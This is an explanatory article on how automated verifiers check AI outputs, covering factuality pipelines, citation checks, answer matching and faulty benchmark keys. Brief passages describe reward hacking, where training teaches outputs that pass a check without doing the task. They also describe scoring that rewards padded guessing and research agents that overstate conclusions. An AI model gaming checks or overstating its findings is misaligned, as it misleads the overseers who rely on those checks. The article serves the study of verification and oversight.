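# Automated verification of AI outputs: how checkers for text and code work, and whether they extend to other kinds of output

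## What a verifier is and when checking is easier than producing

Automated verification of AI outputs uses a program or a second AI model to decide whether an AI system's output is correct. It is needed because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers and computer code far faster than people can read them, and some of what they write is wrong. Engineers already use automated verification to check mathematical results, programs and statements of fact. Images, robot actions and scientific designs are harder to check.

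### The verifier and its two errors

A verifier takes a task and an output and returns a verdict. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) write it as a function V(x, y), where x is a problem, y is a proposed solution, and the value is 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". Most working verifiers also take a reference, which is evidence such as an answer key, a source document, a set of tests or a list of written criteria. The model whose output is being checked is called the generator. Some verifiers return a score instead of a yes or no. A well-designed verifier can also abstain when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. For example, a verifier whose only source is an encyclopaedia from 2019 should abstain on who won an election in 2024.

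Verifiers make two kinds of error. Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them correctly, and a verifier sorts the answers like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here 80 out of 400, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 60 out of 600, or 10%. Someone who sees only the accepted answers cares most about precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which here is 540 out of 620, or about 87%. Precision also depends on the generator, so the same verifier would have lower precision on a weaker model's answers.

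### Four uses

The simplest use of a verifier is evaluation. A lab runs a model on a fixed set of tasks, the verifier accepts or rejects each output, and the model's score is the share of outputs accepted.

A verifier can also pick the best of several answers to the same question, or the generator can keep trying until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues treat precision as the accuracy that retrying approaches with unlimited attempts, so the verifier in the table would raise its generator's accuracy from 60% to about 87%. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker of a different model family. One reason they suggest is that newer models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3, a recent Chinese model family, and in only 1–2%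 of those of the older Llama 3.

The third use of verifiers is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verifier's verdict is the reward, so training adjusts the generator to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts. False acceptances do more harm here than in a one-off evaluation, because training reinforces them. The result is reward hacking, in which outputs satisfy the check without doing the task. The experiments in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used the same verifiers for training and evaluation, with the type of verifier depending on the task. Exact string comparison graded one set of factual questions, a program that recognises equivalent expressions graded the mathematics, and test cases graded the code. For trivia and medical questions, a small language model was given the question, the right answer and the proposed answer,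 and output yes or no.

A verifier can also block bad outputs before they reach a user or before an AI agent acts on them. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes two families of such guards. Guards like Llama Guard sort text into a short list of forbidden categories. Guards like gpt-oss-safeguard read a written policy at the time of use, which makes them more flexible, but they face a trade-off between handling many rules and showing which one an output broke. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, separates checks that run before an agent acts, while it acts and afterwards. Only the first two can prevent a bad action, but they slow the agent down. How much safety they add in return for this delay is still poorly known, since the survey's main finding on it rests on a single study.

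### When checking is cheap

All four uses depend on checking being easier, or more reliable, than producing the answer afresh. An influential 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, discusses how often that holds. A sudoku takes many attempts to fill in but very little effort to check. Factoring is a more extreme case. As Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. For other tasks, checking and producing take about the same effort. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means adding them again. Sometimes checking is harder. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet on a population takes years, even though proposing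 one takes a moment.

Preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem in mathematics, and a computer with enough test cases can mark a program that would be tedious to read. The key or the tests need to be prepared only once, and each later check then takes very little work. This is especially useful in training, where a single problem may be attempted thousands of times. Preparation helps less with some tasks. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", Wei notes that a list of famous players would help but might omit a correct answer.

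From this Wei draws what he calls "verifier's law": the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and AI will end up solving every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means five things:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely (low noise).
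5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting right from wrong.

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar argument in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. His conditions are that an attempt can start over from the same point, that many attempts are practical, and that some automatic process can reward each one. Wei's list doesn't include the first condition. Starting over is easy when the output is text, but much harder when a robot has just dropped a glass.

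Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It has worked on problems that have all five properties, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. The law is a sensible guide to where progress will come first, but Wei offers no measurement to support the word "proportional" in his statement of it.

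His examples concern effort, but a language model used as a verifier may also be able to recognise an answer it could not have produced, much as a person picks a half-forgotten name from a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this with invented facts that no model could have seen before, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. During training, they asked the models what the cure was and whether a given substance was the cure. The models consistently learned to answer the second question before the first. Flagship models from Google and OpenAI showed the same pattern on real share prices and basketball scores.

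In the same experiments, when Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed answer, the models produced only the new answer but still confirmed both the new and the old. News reports rarely retract the facts they replace, so a model that checks answers from memory, without a reference, may well accept an outdated one.

### The halting program and the replies to it

Any verifier can be turned into a generator, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. The difference between checking and producing is the computation this search takes. The P versus NP question is whether a clever method can always avoid the search. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP lie outside P, and many people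 conclude from this that checking is easier than producing.

A forum post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that the lesson comes from a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it follows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. The post also gives an example where checking is harder, which is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints one word and ends will do, but no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

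One reply to the example is that the person who requested the program can reject it if they can't tell whether it halts, and ask for a plainer one, such as a program with no loops or recursive calls. Another is that "verify" in complexity theory means checking a proof, and the generator in the example never supplied one. A third commenter offers a clearer example. Making a semiprime, a product of two primes, is easy, but confirming that a large number is a semiprime is very hard. This difficulty also disappears if the maker supplies the two primes.

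*Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) proves a general version of that last point. Any fast generator that uses random bits can pass those bits on with each output. The verifier reruns the generator on them and accepts if the same output appears. This check is fast because the generator is fast, but it shows only that the generator can produce the output. That is enough when everything the generator produces is correct by construction. A language model can produce false answers, and rerunning it with the same random bits reproduces them, so they would pass the check too.

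In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize the belief that finding true statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking statements that someone supplies.

The deeper disagreement under the post is about adversaries. One side argues that a verifier must handle every output it may receive, including those an adversary has chosen to fool it. Sending back unclear work doesn't help if the bad output looks clear. On this view, reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. The other side replies that hidden flaws are hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody points them out, and a second AI system can do that. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues similarly in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large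 body of code but much better at judging whether a suspected bug is real. One commenter objected that confirming bugs one by one never establishes that none are left, which is what the user wants to know. This objection seems right, because although such a critic lowers the false acceptance rate, the bugs it finds don't show how many it misses.

John Wentworth applies the argument to everyday goods in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He disagrees with a belief he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that checking is generally easy. His example is a desk and chair that seem fine but leave him with a sore neck hours later. The buyer did not know what to look for, so the maker had no reason to get it right. Wentworth argues that the properties that are easy to check rarely include all the ones that matter. Some readers replied that he was attacking the wrong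 claim, because "easier than producing" is weaker than "easy", and noticing that a chair is uncomfortable is still less work than building a better one.

The difficulty of checking depends largely on what the verifier is allowed to reject. A verifier that can demand evidence and reject whatever it can't follow has a fairly easy job, but it will reject some correct outputs. If it must decide correctly on every output, the halting example applies fully. Wentworth's point holds in both cases, because no amount of evidence helps with a property that nobody thought to ask about.

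### Correctness and provenance

Rerunning a language model can show that a text is what that model produces, which establishes the text's provenance but not its correctness. New tools make the two easy to confuse. On 2 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic unveiled FlashProve, a research prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the process starts from a mathematical fingerprint of the model. After each reply the provider can generate a proof, which the customer checks against the fingerprint without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that define it.

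Checking the proof takes much less computation than producing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that checking a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) on a model with 400 billion parameters takes about 17 seconds and 19 megabytes of data. Producing the proof took roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing time as running the model normally. The customer must also get the fingerprint from a trusted source other than the provider, and the proof covers only the parts of the reply selected for checking.

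The proof would still pass if the model had written that Madrid is the capital of France. Ticong says that accuracy, safety and fitness for a task need separate evaluations. Knowing which model produced an answer helps only indirectly in judging whether it is correct. For example, a company that has measured a model's error rate can rely on that rate only while the same model is answering, which FlashProve could confirm.

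### Which check to try first

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a trade-off between two kinds of checks. Checks run as code are reliable and easy to inspect, but limited in what they can express. Language models can judge almost anything, but they make mistakes and are hard to control. It therefore makes sense to start with the strictest check the task allows and use a less strict one only when something the stricter check needs is missing.

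Formal proof is the strongest kind of check. It needs a specification, which is an exact statement in a formal language of what a correct output must satisfy. It also needs a proof that the output meets the specification, in a form that a small trusted program can check line by line. An accepted proof covers every case the specification describes. Writing the specification is the hard part, and for ordinary software it can take as much work as writing the program. If nobody has written a specification, the next option is to run the output on tests with known results. This requires an output that can be run and a safe place to run it, and it checks only the cases the tests cover.

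Many outputs cannot be run, so a verifier must check them against something else. If the question has a single known answer, an answer key is enough, provided that the comparison treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. Factual prose usually has no key, so the verifier needs reliable, current and relevant sources, and a method for deciding whether a passage supports a statement. Written criteria are the last resort, for outputs such as an essay or a piece of advice that no source can settle. The criteria must be specific enough for two readers to apply in the same way, and they need a human or model judge whose errors have been measured.

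A task can sometimes move up this order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka start with outputs already labeled, for example, as "correct" or "incorrect". A language model writes small Python programs that might tell the two apart, and a search selects a small set of programs whose combined result best matches the labels. The finished verifier is ordinary code that anyone can read and run, but someone has to supply the labels first.

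## Checking statements against outside sources

A language model's written answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT biographies, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. They therefore broke the text into short claims, checked each claim against a chosen source, and reported the share that the source supported.

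They used Wikipedia as the source. Human annotators scored the biographies at 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Annotation cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version that came within two points of the human scores. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the procedure to other topics with SAFE, which replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many systems that followed.

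Suppose a model writes this about an invented architect, Marta Keller: "She moved to Lyon in 1998 and designed its first, and loveliest, floating library." A verifier needs six steps to reach a verdict on that sentence.

### Splitting the text into claims

The Keller sentence contains three claims that a source could confirm or refute: she moved to Lyon in 1998, she designed a floating library there, and it was the city's first. A splitter that divides the sentence further produces trivial claims such as "Lyon is a city". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found many of these in SAFE's output. From one statement about a museum, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. Another of its claims was "3.2 is a number". Trivial claims raise the score, and overlapping ones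 count the same fact several times. Song and colleagues' system, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe an event or a state, and keeps details such as time and place attached. Annotators comparing the two systems' claims preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

A splitter can also split too little, leaving several facts in one claim and making a wrong detail easier to miss. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues compared splitters in six test settings in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, while a method that splits only when the verifier seems to need it produced 1.7. They trained a small model to split text as finely as their verifier could handle. It produced an average of 8.1 claims, and verification scored about 72 out of 100, two points higher than with VeriScore's prompt.

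Some statements lose meaning when split into smaller claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that a 1968 championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A source can confirm the win and the reputation without confirming that the win strengthened the reputation.

For this reason, *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps simple sentences whole. The system lists the people, places and things in a sentence and links each pair that the sentence connects through a checkable fact. If the links form one network in which no two items are more than three links apart, the system checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, it checks each link in turn, using the full sentence as context. When the evidence doesn't settle a link, the system rewrites that part as a separate claim and searches again.

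### Restoring context and removing what cannot be checked

The verifier has to replace "she" with Marta Keller's name before it can search for evidence that "She moved to Lyon in 1998". FActScore's splitter left pronouns in place, which does little harm in a biography, where "she" is nearly always the subject, but makes claims from other kinds of text impossible to check. SAFE rewrites each claim after splitting, which is slow. Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4. VeriScore instead gives the model up to three sentences before and one sentence after the sentence being split, so that the claims are complete from the start. Magomere and colleagues restore the context before splitting. All these methods can attach the wrong context. If the previous sentence was about Keller's sister, the verifier may check whether the sister moved to Lyon.

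Missing context is very common. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses test statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. In a first pass, a language model looked at each statement on its own and marked about 42% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One example was "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" referred to.

A checker must also remove opinions, advice and fiction, because outside sources can't settle them. If they stay in, they are usually counted as unsupported, which lowers a text's score even when it contains no errors. If the filter removes too much, real errors go unchecked. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance filter also removed claims that a source could have settled. VeriScore's extractor found 0.03 checkable claims per sentence in short stories and 2.31 in non-fiction passages.

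### Searching for evidence

The verifier can search either the open web or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. A fixed collection is cheaper and more consistent, but it covers less. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with a Wikipedia search for questions about well-known kinds of object. The number of supported claims per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. The match would probably be worse for recent news or specialist topics.

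Most systems then read only snippets, the short extracts that a search engine displays under each link. Snippets often lack context and repeat each other. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which SAFE ran five searches on one claim, and repetitive snippets led it to accept that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. Another system ran one search, processed the top five results more carefully, and got the answer right.

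Retrieving more text doesn't solve this. In Song and colleagues' human study, the first search result helped to settle a claim 36% of the time and the tenth only 13%. The *ElementCheck* experiments show the same problem in a complete verifier, built on the small model GPT-4o-mini. Its false acceptance rate was 84% with ten search results per sentence, 89% with twenty, and 91% with passages from full web pages. A second search, aimed at the parts of the sentence that the first had not settled, lowered the false acceptance rate to 48% but raised the false rejection rate from 5% to 11%, which is a good tradeoff for most uses.

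Reserving the second search for structurally complex sentences cut the share of sentences searched twice from 59% to 21%, and accuracy stayed about the same. However, ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore is narrower than these figures suggest. On 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, they were equally good at separating supported from unsupported sentences. ElementCheck was better only at distinguishing sentences that the evidence contradicted from those it neither supported nor contradicted.

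### Judging each claim

The distinction between unsupported and contradicted claims matters because few unsupported claims are contradicted. In Song and colleagues' study, annotators compared 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% unresolved. VeriScore's automatic verifier also leaves some claims unresolved. For example, it marked as unsupported the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, because no search result mentioned both the animals and the era. Nothing contradicted the claim either, so the verdict doesn't show that the model made it up.

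Many systems merge "contradicted" and "unresolved" into a single "unsupported" label, which makes their scores hard to interpret. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) checked biographies by six models against a limited set of retrieved documents, and no model had more than 15% of its claims supported. Human annotators with access to Wikipedia had judged 58% of the older ChatGPT's claims to be supported. The methods differ in other ways too, but the gap probably reflects how little text the search returned more than how often the models were wrong.

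A checker should report unresolved claims separately, as abstentions. A failed search is more suspicious for some claims than for others. The year Marta Keller moved house may never have appeared online, but a city's first floating library would almost certainly have made the local news.

### Combining the verdicts

A sentence usually passes only if every claim in it passes, so splitting it into more claims raises the chance of rejecting a true sentence. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent. A true sentence split into three claims then fails 14% of the time, and one split into eleven fails 43% of the time. Those claim counts are realistic. In Magomere and colleagues' tests, VeriScore's prompt produced between two and three claims from a single sentence, and FActScore's produced about eleven.

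For a whole response, FActScore reports only precision, the share of claims that the source supports. A model can get a perfect score by writing a single safe sentence. SAFE therefore adds a measure of recall, meaning how much of the expected information the response contains. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported claims, and K the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain, then:

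- Precision = S / (S + N)
- Recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S is 0

If a response has 15 supported and 5 unsupported claims, and K is 64, precision is 15/20, or 0.75, and recall is 15/64, or 0.23. F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high, is 0.36.

The result depends heavily on K, which researchers set in different ways. VeriScore uses the median number of claims that the tested models produce for each kind of question. That gave 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations and 32 for LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed answers. *FactAlign* used 100. The same response would score as follows:

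| K | Precision | Recall at K | F1 at K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A high K also rewards padding. Suppose the model adds ten claims and three of them are supported. Precision falls from 0.75 to 0.60, but at K = 64, F1 rises from 0.36 to 0.38. As long as a response has fewer than K supported claims, an extra claim raises F1 on average if its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1, or 18% in this example. A model trained on this score would learn to keep guessing. At K = 11, the same ten claims would lower F1 from 0.86 to 0.75.

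Later work has moved away from K. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops recall and reports the number of supported claims alongside precision, because a median is a poor estimate of how many claims a perfect answer would contain. Jafari and colleagues object that a K taken from the models' own answers measures the models against each other. They retrieve documents on the question, extract the facts, have a language model rate each fact's importance, and count how many important facts the response covers. On LongFact, GPT-4o-mini covered 43% of the facts. This measure is closer to what a reader means by a complete answer, but it depends on the search finding the right documents.

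### What a citation check establishes

Many AI products now attach links to their statements, so a verifier can apparently skip the search step and check whether the linked page supports the sentence. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) applied this check to research reports that 14 models each wrote using web search. A program paired every sentence with its link, fetched the page and recorded whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

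For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures may be somewhat too harsh because the program applied a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover, and counted uncertain cases as failures. Other checks have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also points out that a cited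 source may not exist, which requires a separate check.

Even a perfect citation check shows only that the source supports the statement. The source may be wrong, outdated or disputed, and statements without a link are not checked. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores the links in the reports it checks. Its agent extracts statements about numbers, dates, events and people, searches the web for each, and labels it right, wrong or unknown. Manus did best of nine commercial research systems, with 82% of its statements labelled right. This method is closer to testing truth than a citation check is, but it measures agreement with whatever the search finds.

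A report can mislead even when every citation is accurate. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gives the example of a paper in which an image generator beats a rival in human ratings but loses to it on an automatic benchmark. A report that concludes from the ratings that the generator is better would pass a citation check. To catch such cases, their method uses one agent to collect passages that support each conclusion and another to look for passages that limit or contradict it. A model judge then scores how far the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Every system tested produced some materially overstated conclusions, with the share ranging from 23–32% for two recent GPT models to 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

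Product features help more with citing statements than with checking them. Onweller and colleagues mention Anthropic's Citations API, a developer service that links statements to the exact characters in a source document. The links help people check citations faster, but the service doesn't check whether the passage is enough to support the statement. DRACO is the evaluation closest to everyday use, with 100 tasks taken from real requests to Perplexity. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, the best research agent reached only 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy.

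### DeepFact and the limits of expert labels

To check a specialist report, a verifier has to compare each claim with the wider scientific literature. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier built for this purpose. The researchers needed claims with reliable labels to test it, but found that specialists working alone could not supply them.

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each student proposed research questions in an area where they had published as first author. AI research systems wrote reports on the questions, and each student chose three reports and checked about 40 sentences in each. Roughly a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences in which the researchers had planted an error, for example by reversing cause and effect or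 dropping an important qualifier. The others were narrow, correct statements that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The students got 60.8% of the hidden tests right, although they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. The test is therefore good evidence that experts miss mistakes in long technical reports, but it included only 23 correct statements, so it is weak evidence of how often they reject true ones.

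Huang and colleagues' answer is a method they call audit-then-score, in which labels stay open to challenge:

1. A new verifier judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasoning behind the current label and keeps whichever is stronger.
4. The verifier is then scored against the updated labels.

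The specialists acted as auditors three times, each time against a stronger AI agent, without being told how good the agents were. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% in the first, unaided round to 80.4%, 85.3%, and 90.9% in the three audits. Together, these are the paper's "four rounds".

The details suggest that this gain came from the agent's input rather than simply from looking at the same claims again. In Huang and colleagues' breakdown of the hidden claims, specialists corrected their own mistake in 22.4% of cases, and the agent had the right answer in every one of these. A wrong answer from the agent led them to abandon a right one in only 2.8% of cases. As in Leike's example of bugs in code, people were better at judging a suspected error than at finding one, but an error that both the person and the agent miss stays in the benchmark. The work took more than 400 expert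 hours, about two-thirds of them in the first round.

The verifier, DeepFact-Eval, differs from SAFE mainly in how much it reads. It first reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context. It then writes several broad search queries, retrieves documents and summarises them. For each document, it asks follow-up questions about details the summary may have left out, such as the exact conditions of an experiment. If there is still too little evidence and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict with its reasons.

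DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4% of 621 test claims correctly and SAFE 55.9%, with both using GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. VeriScore reached 52.5%, and the best general-purpose research agent 69.1%. DeepFact-Eval's advantage over SAFE comes entirely from rejecting fewer supported claims, 12% compared with SAFE's 59%. The published precision figures imply that both accepted roughly a fifth to a quarter of the unsupported claims, with SAFE accepting slightly fewer. DeepFact-Eval is therefore the better choice for someone who wants fewer false alarms, but it doesn't appear to let fewer errors through.

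The comparison also favours DeepFact-Eval because it was the challenger in two of the three audits, so its arguments helped shape the labels later used to score it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to a challenger's style, and they plan regular expert reviews. On two older benchmarks built without it, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 82% and 85% of the labels, which suggests that the main result is not just a product of how the new benchmark was built. Cost is a bigger obstacle, since each claim costs about $1.16 to check and a long report can contain hundreds. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

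### Wrong labels in fact-checking benchmarks

Simpler benchmarks contain wrong labels too. Seo and colleagues ran four language models on 1,749 examples from their 14 benchmarks, each pairing a document with a statement that it does or doesn't support. They looked for cases where a model disagreed with the human label. Three further model judges then examined that model's reasoning, and the researchers read the 344 examples where all three found it sound. The original label was wrong in 117 of these. Another 159 were ambiguous, for instance because the document gave 1000.3 and the statement 1,000. The model was clearly mistaken in only 68. The true number of wrong labels is probably higher, because this method can't find errors that all four models share with the annotators.

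Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed which verifier looked best. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth out of nine, behind larger general models. It had done unusually well on the ambiguous examples, scoring 31 out of 100 against 9 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Seo and colleagues suspect that benchmarks differ in how they label borderline cases. If so, a verifier can gain points by matching a benchmark's labeling conventions without being any better at checking facts. They also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt helped 11 of the 12 general models they tested, and o1 with these examples scored highest.

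## Checking mathematical answers and chains of reasoning

Most mathematical questions in benchmarks have one right answer, so a verifier can compare a model's final answer with a key instead of searching for evidence. This comparison takes little compute, but the matching program can fail, the key can be wrong, and the comparison does not show how the model reached its answer. A verifier for proofs has to check the reasoning, because a proof has no final answer to compare.

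### Matching an answer to a key

The verifier first has to find the answer in the response, so developers usually tell the model to put it in a box at the end. An exact matcher accepts the answer only if it has the same characters as the answer key, so it rejects 1/2 when the key has 0.5. A symbolic matcher, such as Hugging Face's free tool Math-Verify, converts both answers to algebraic expressions and tests whether they are equal. A trained matcher is a language model, usually a small one, that reads the question, the key and the response and outputs a verdict.

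Symbolic matchers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify and two similar tools on answers from a reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers that the tools accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and as many as 22% on a hard set of problems. Such tools can fail to recognise that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, or that 3 hours is 180 minutes. On general science questions, Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers. False rejections were also more common for stronger models, because they solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

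A trained matcher can recover many of the correct answers that a symbolic matcher rejects. Among mathematical answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the best trained matcher in the study found 86% of the correct ones, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. It therefore makes sense to run the symbolic matcher first and send only its rejections to a model. Huang and colleagues also showed that some models accept blank characters or garbled text as correct answers, which matters most when a generator trains on the verdicts.

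Two benchmarks from 2025 with similar names measure these errors. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built VerifierBench from cases that are hard to match. They collected over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models and discarded those on which several small models gave the same verdict. A larger model then judged the rest under different prompts, and people labelled the responses on which its verdicts differed. GPT-4.1 judged 81.1% of the test cases correctly. CompassVerifier, a matcher the team trained, reached 85.0% in its smallest version and 90.8% in its largest. The largest version did worst on mathematics, at 84.1%, compared with 95.1% on factual knowledge. Error rates on ordinary answers should be much lower, since the benchmark leaves out the easy cases.

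Some errors came from ignoring what the question asked for. If the task is to simplify 6/8, a response of 6/8 has the same value as the key but is still wrong. If the key lists several acceptable answers, a response needs to give only one of them. General models also did badly at checking long sequences, where every item has to match, and often failed to detect that a response was cut off or repeating itself.

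*VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tested verifiers on nearly 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one long response from the same model. On the mathematics questions, xVerify-9B, a trained matcher, accepted only 54% of the correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, accepted 92%. xVerify still had the higher accuracy, 83% against 78%, because it accepted fewer wrong answers, so anyone choosing on accuracy alone would pick the verifier that rejects almost half of the correct answers. The experiment gave each verifier only eight tokens for its verdict, and several models that normally reason before answering returned nothing usable.

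### When the key is wrong

Even a perfect matcher marks answers incorrectly if the answer key is wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. To avoid comparing formulas, they supplied values for the quantities in each problem and asked for a number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right, but the first round of marking credited it with fewer. When the organisers took the rejected answers back to the specialists, several of the specialists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors, and Astra's answer was correct in every such case.

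The specialists had a reason to recheck their work only where the model disagreed with it. The key probably has few errors on the other problems, because a wrong answer is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident when both are long decimals. However, some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a key and an answer could share a mistake. Two of the questions also didn't specify a convention, and the final key accepts more than one answer to them.

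Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found far more faults in older benchmarks. They gave physicists 250 questions from four benchmarks on which the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The physicists decided what had gone wrong in each case:

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Question or key at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
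|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was at fault in only 12 cases. PHYBench's grader scores a formula by how many edits would turn it into the one in the answer key. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. In HLE-Physics, the physics part of a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, most of the faults were wrong keys, ambiguous questions or missing assumptions.

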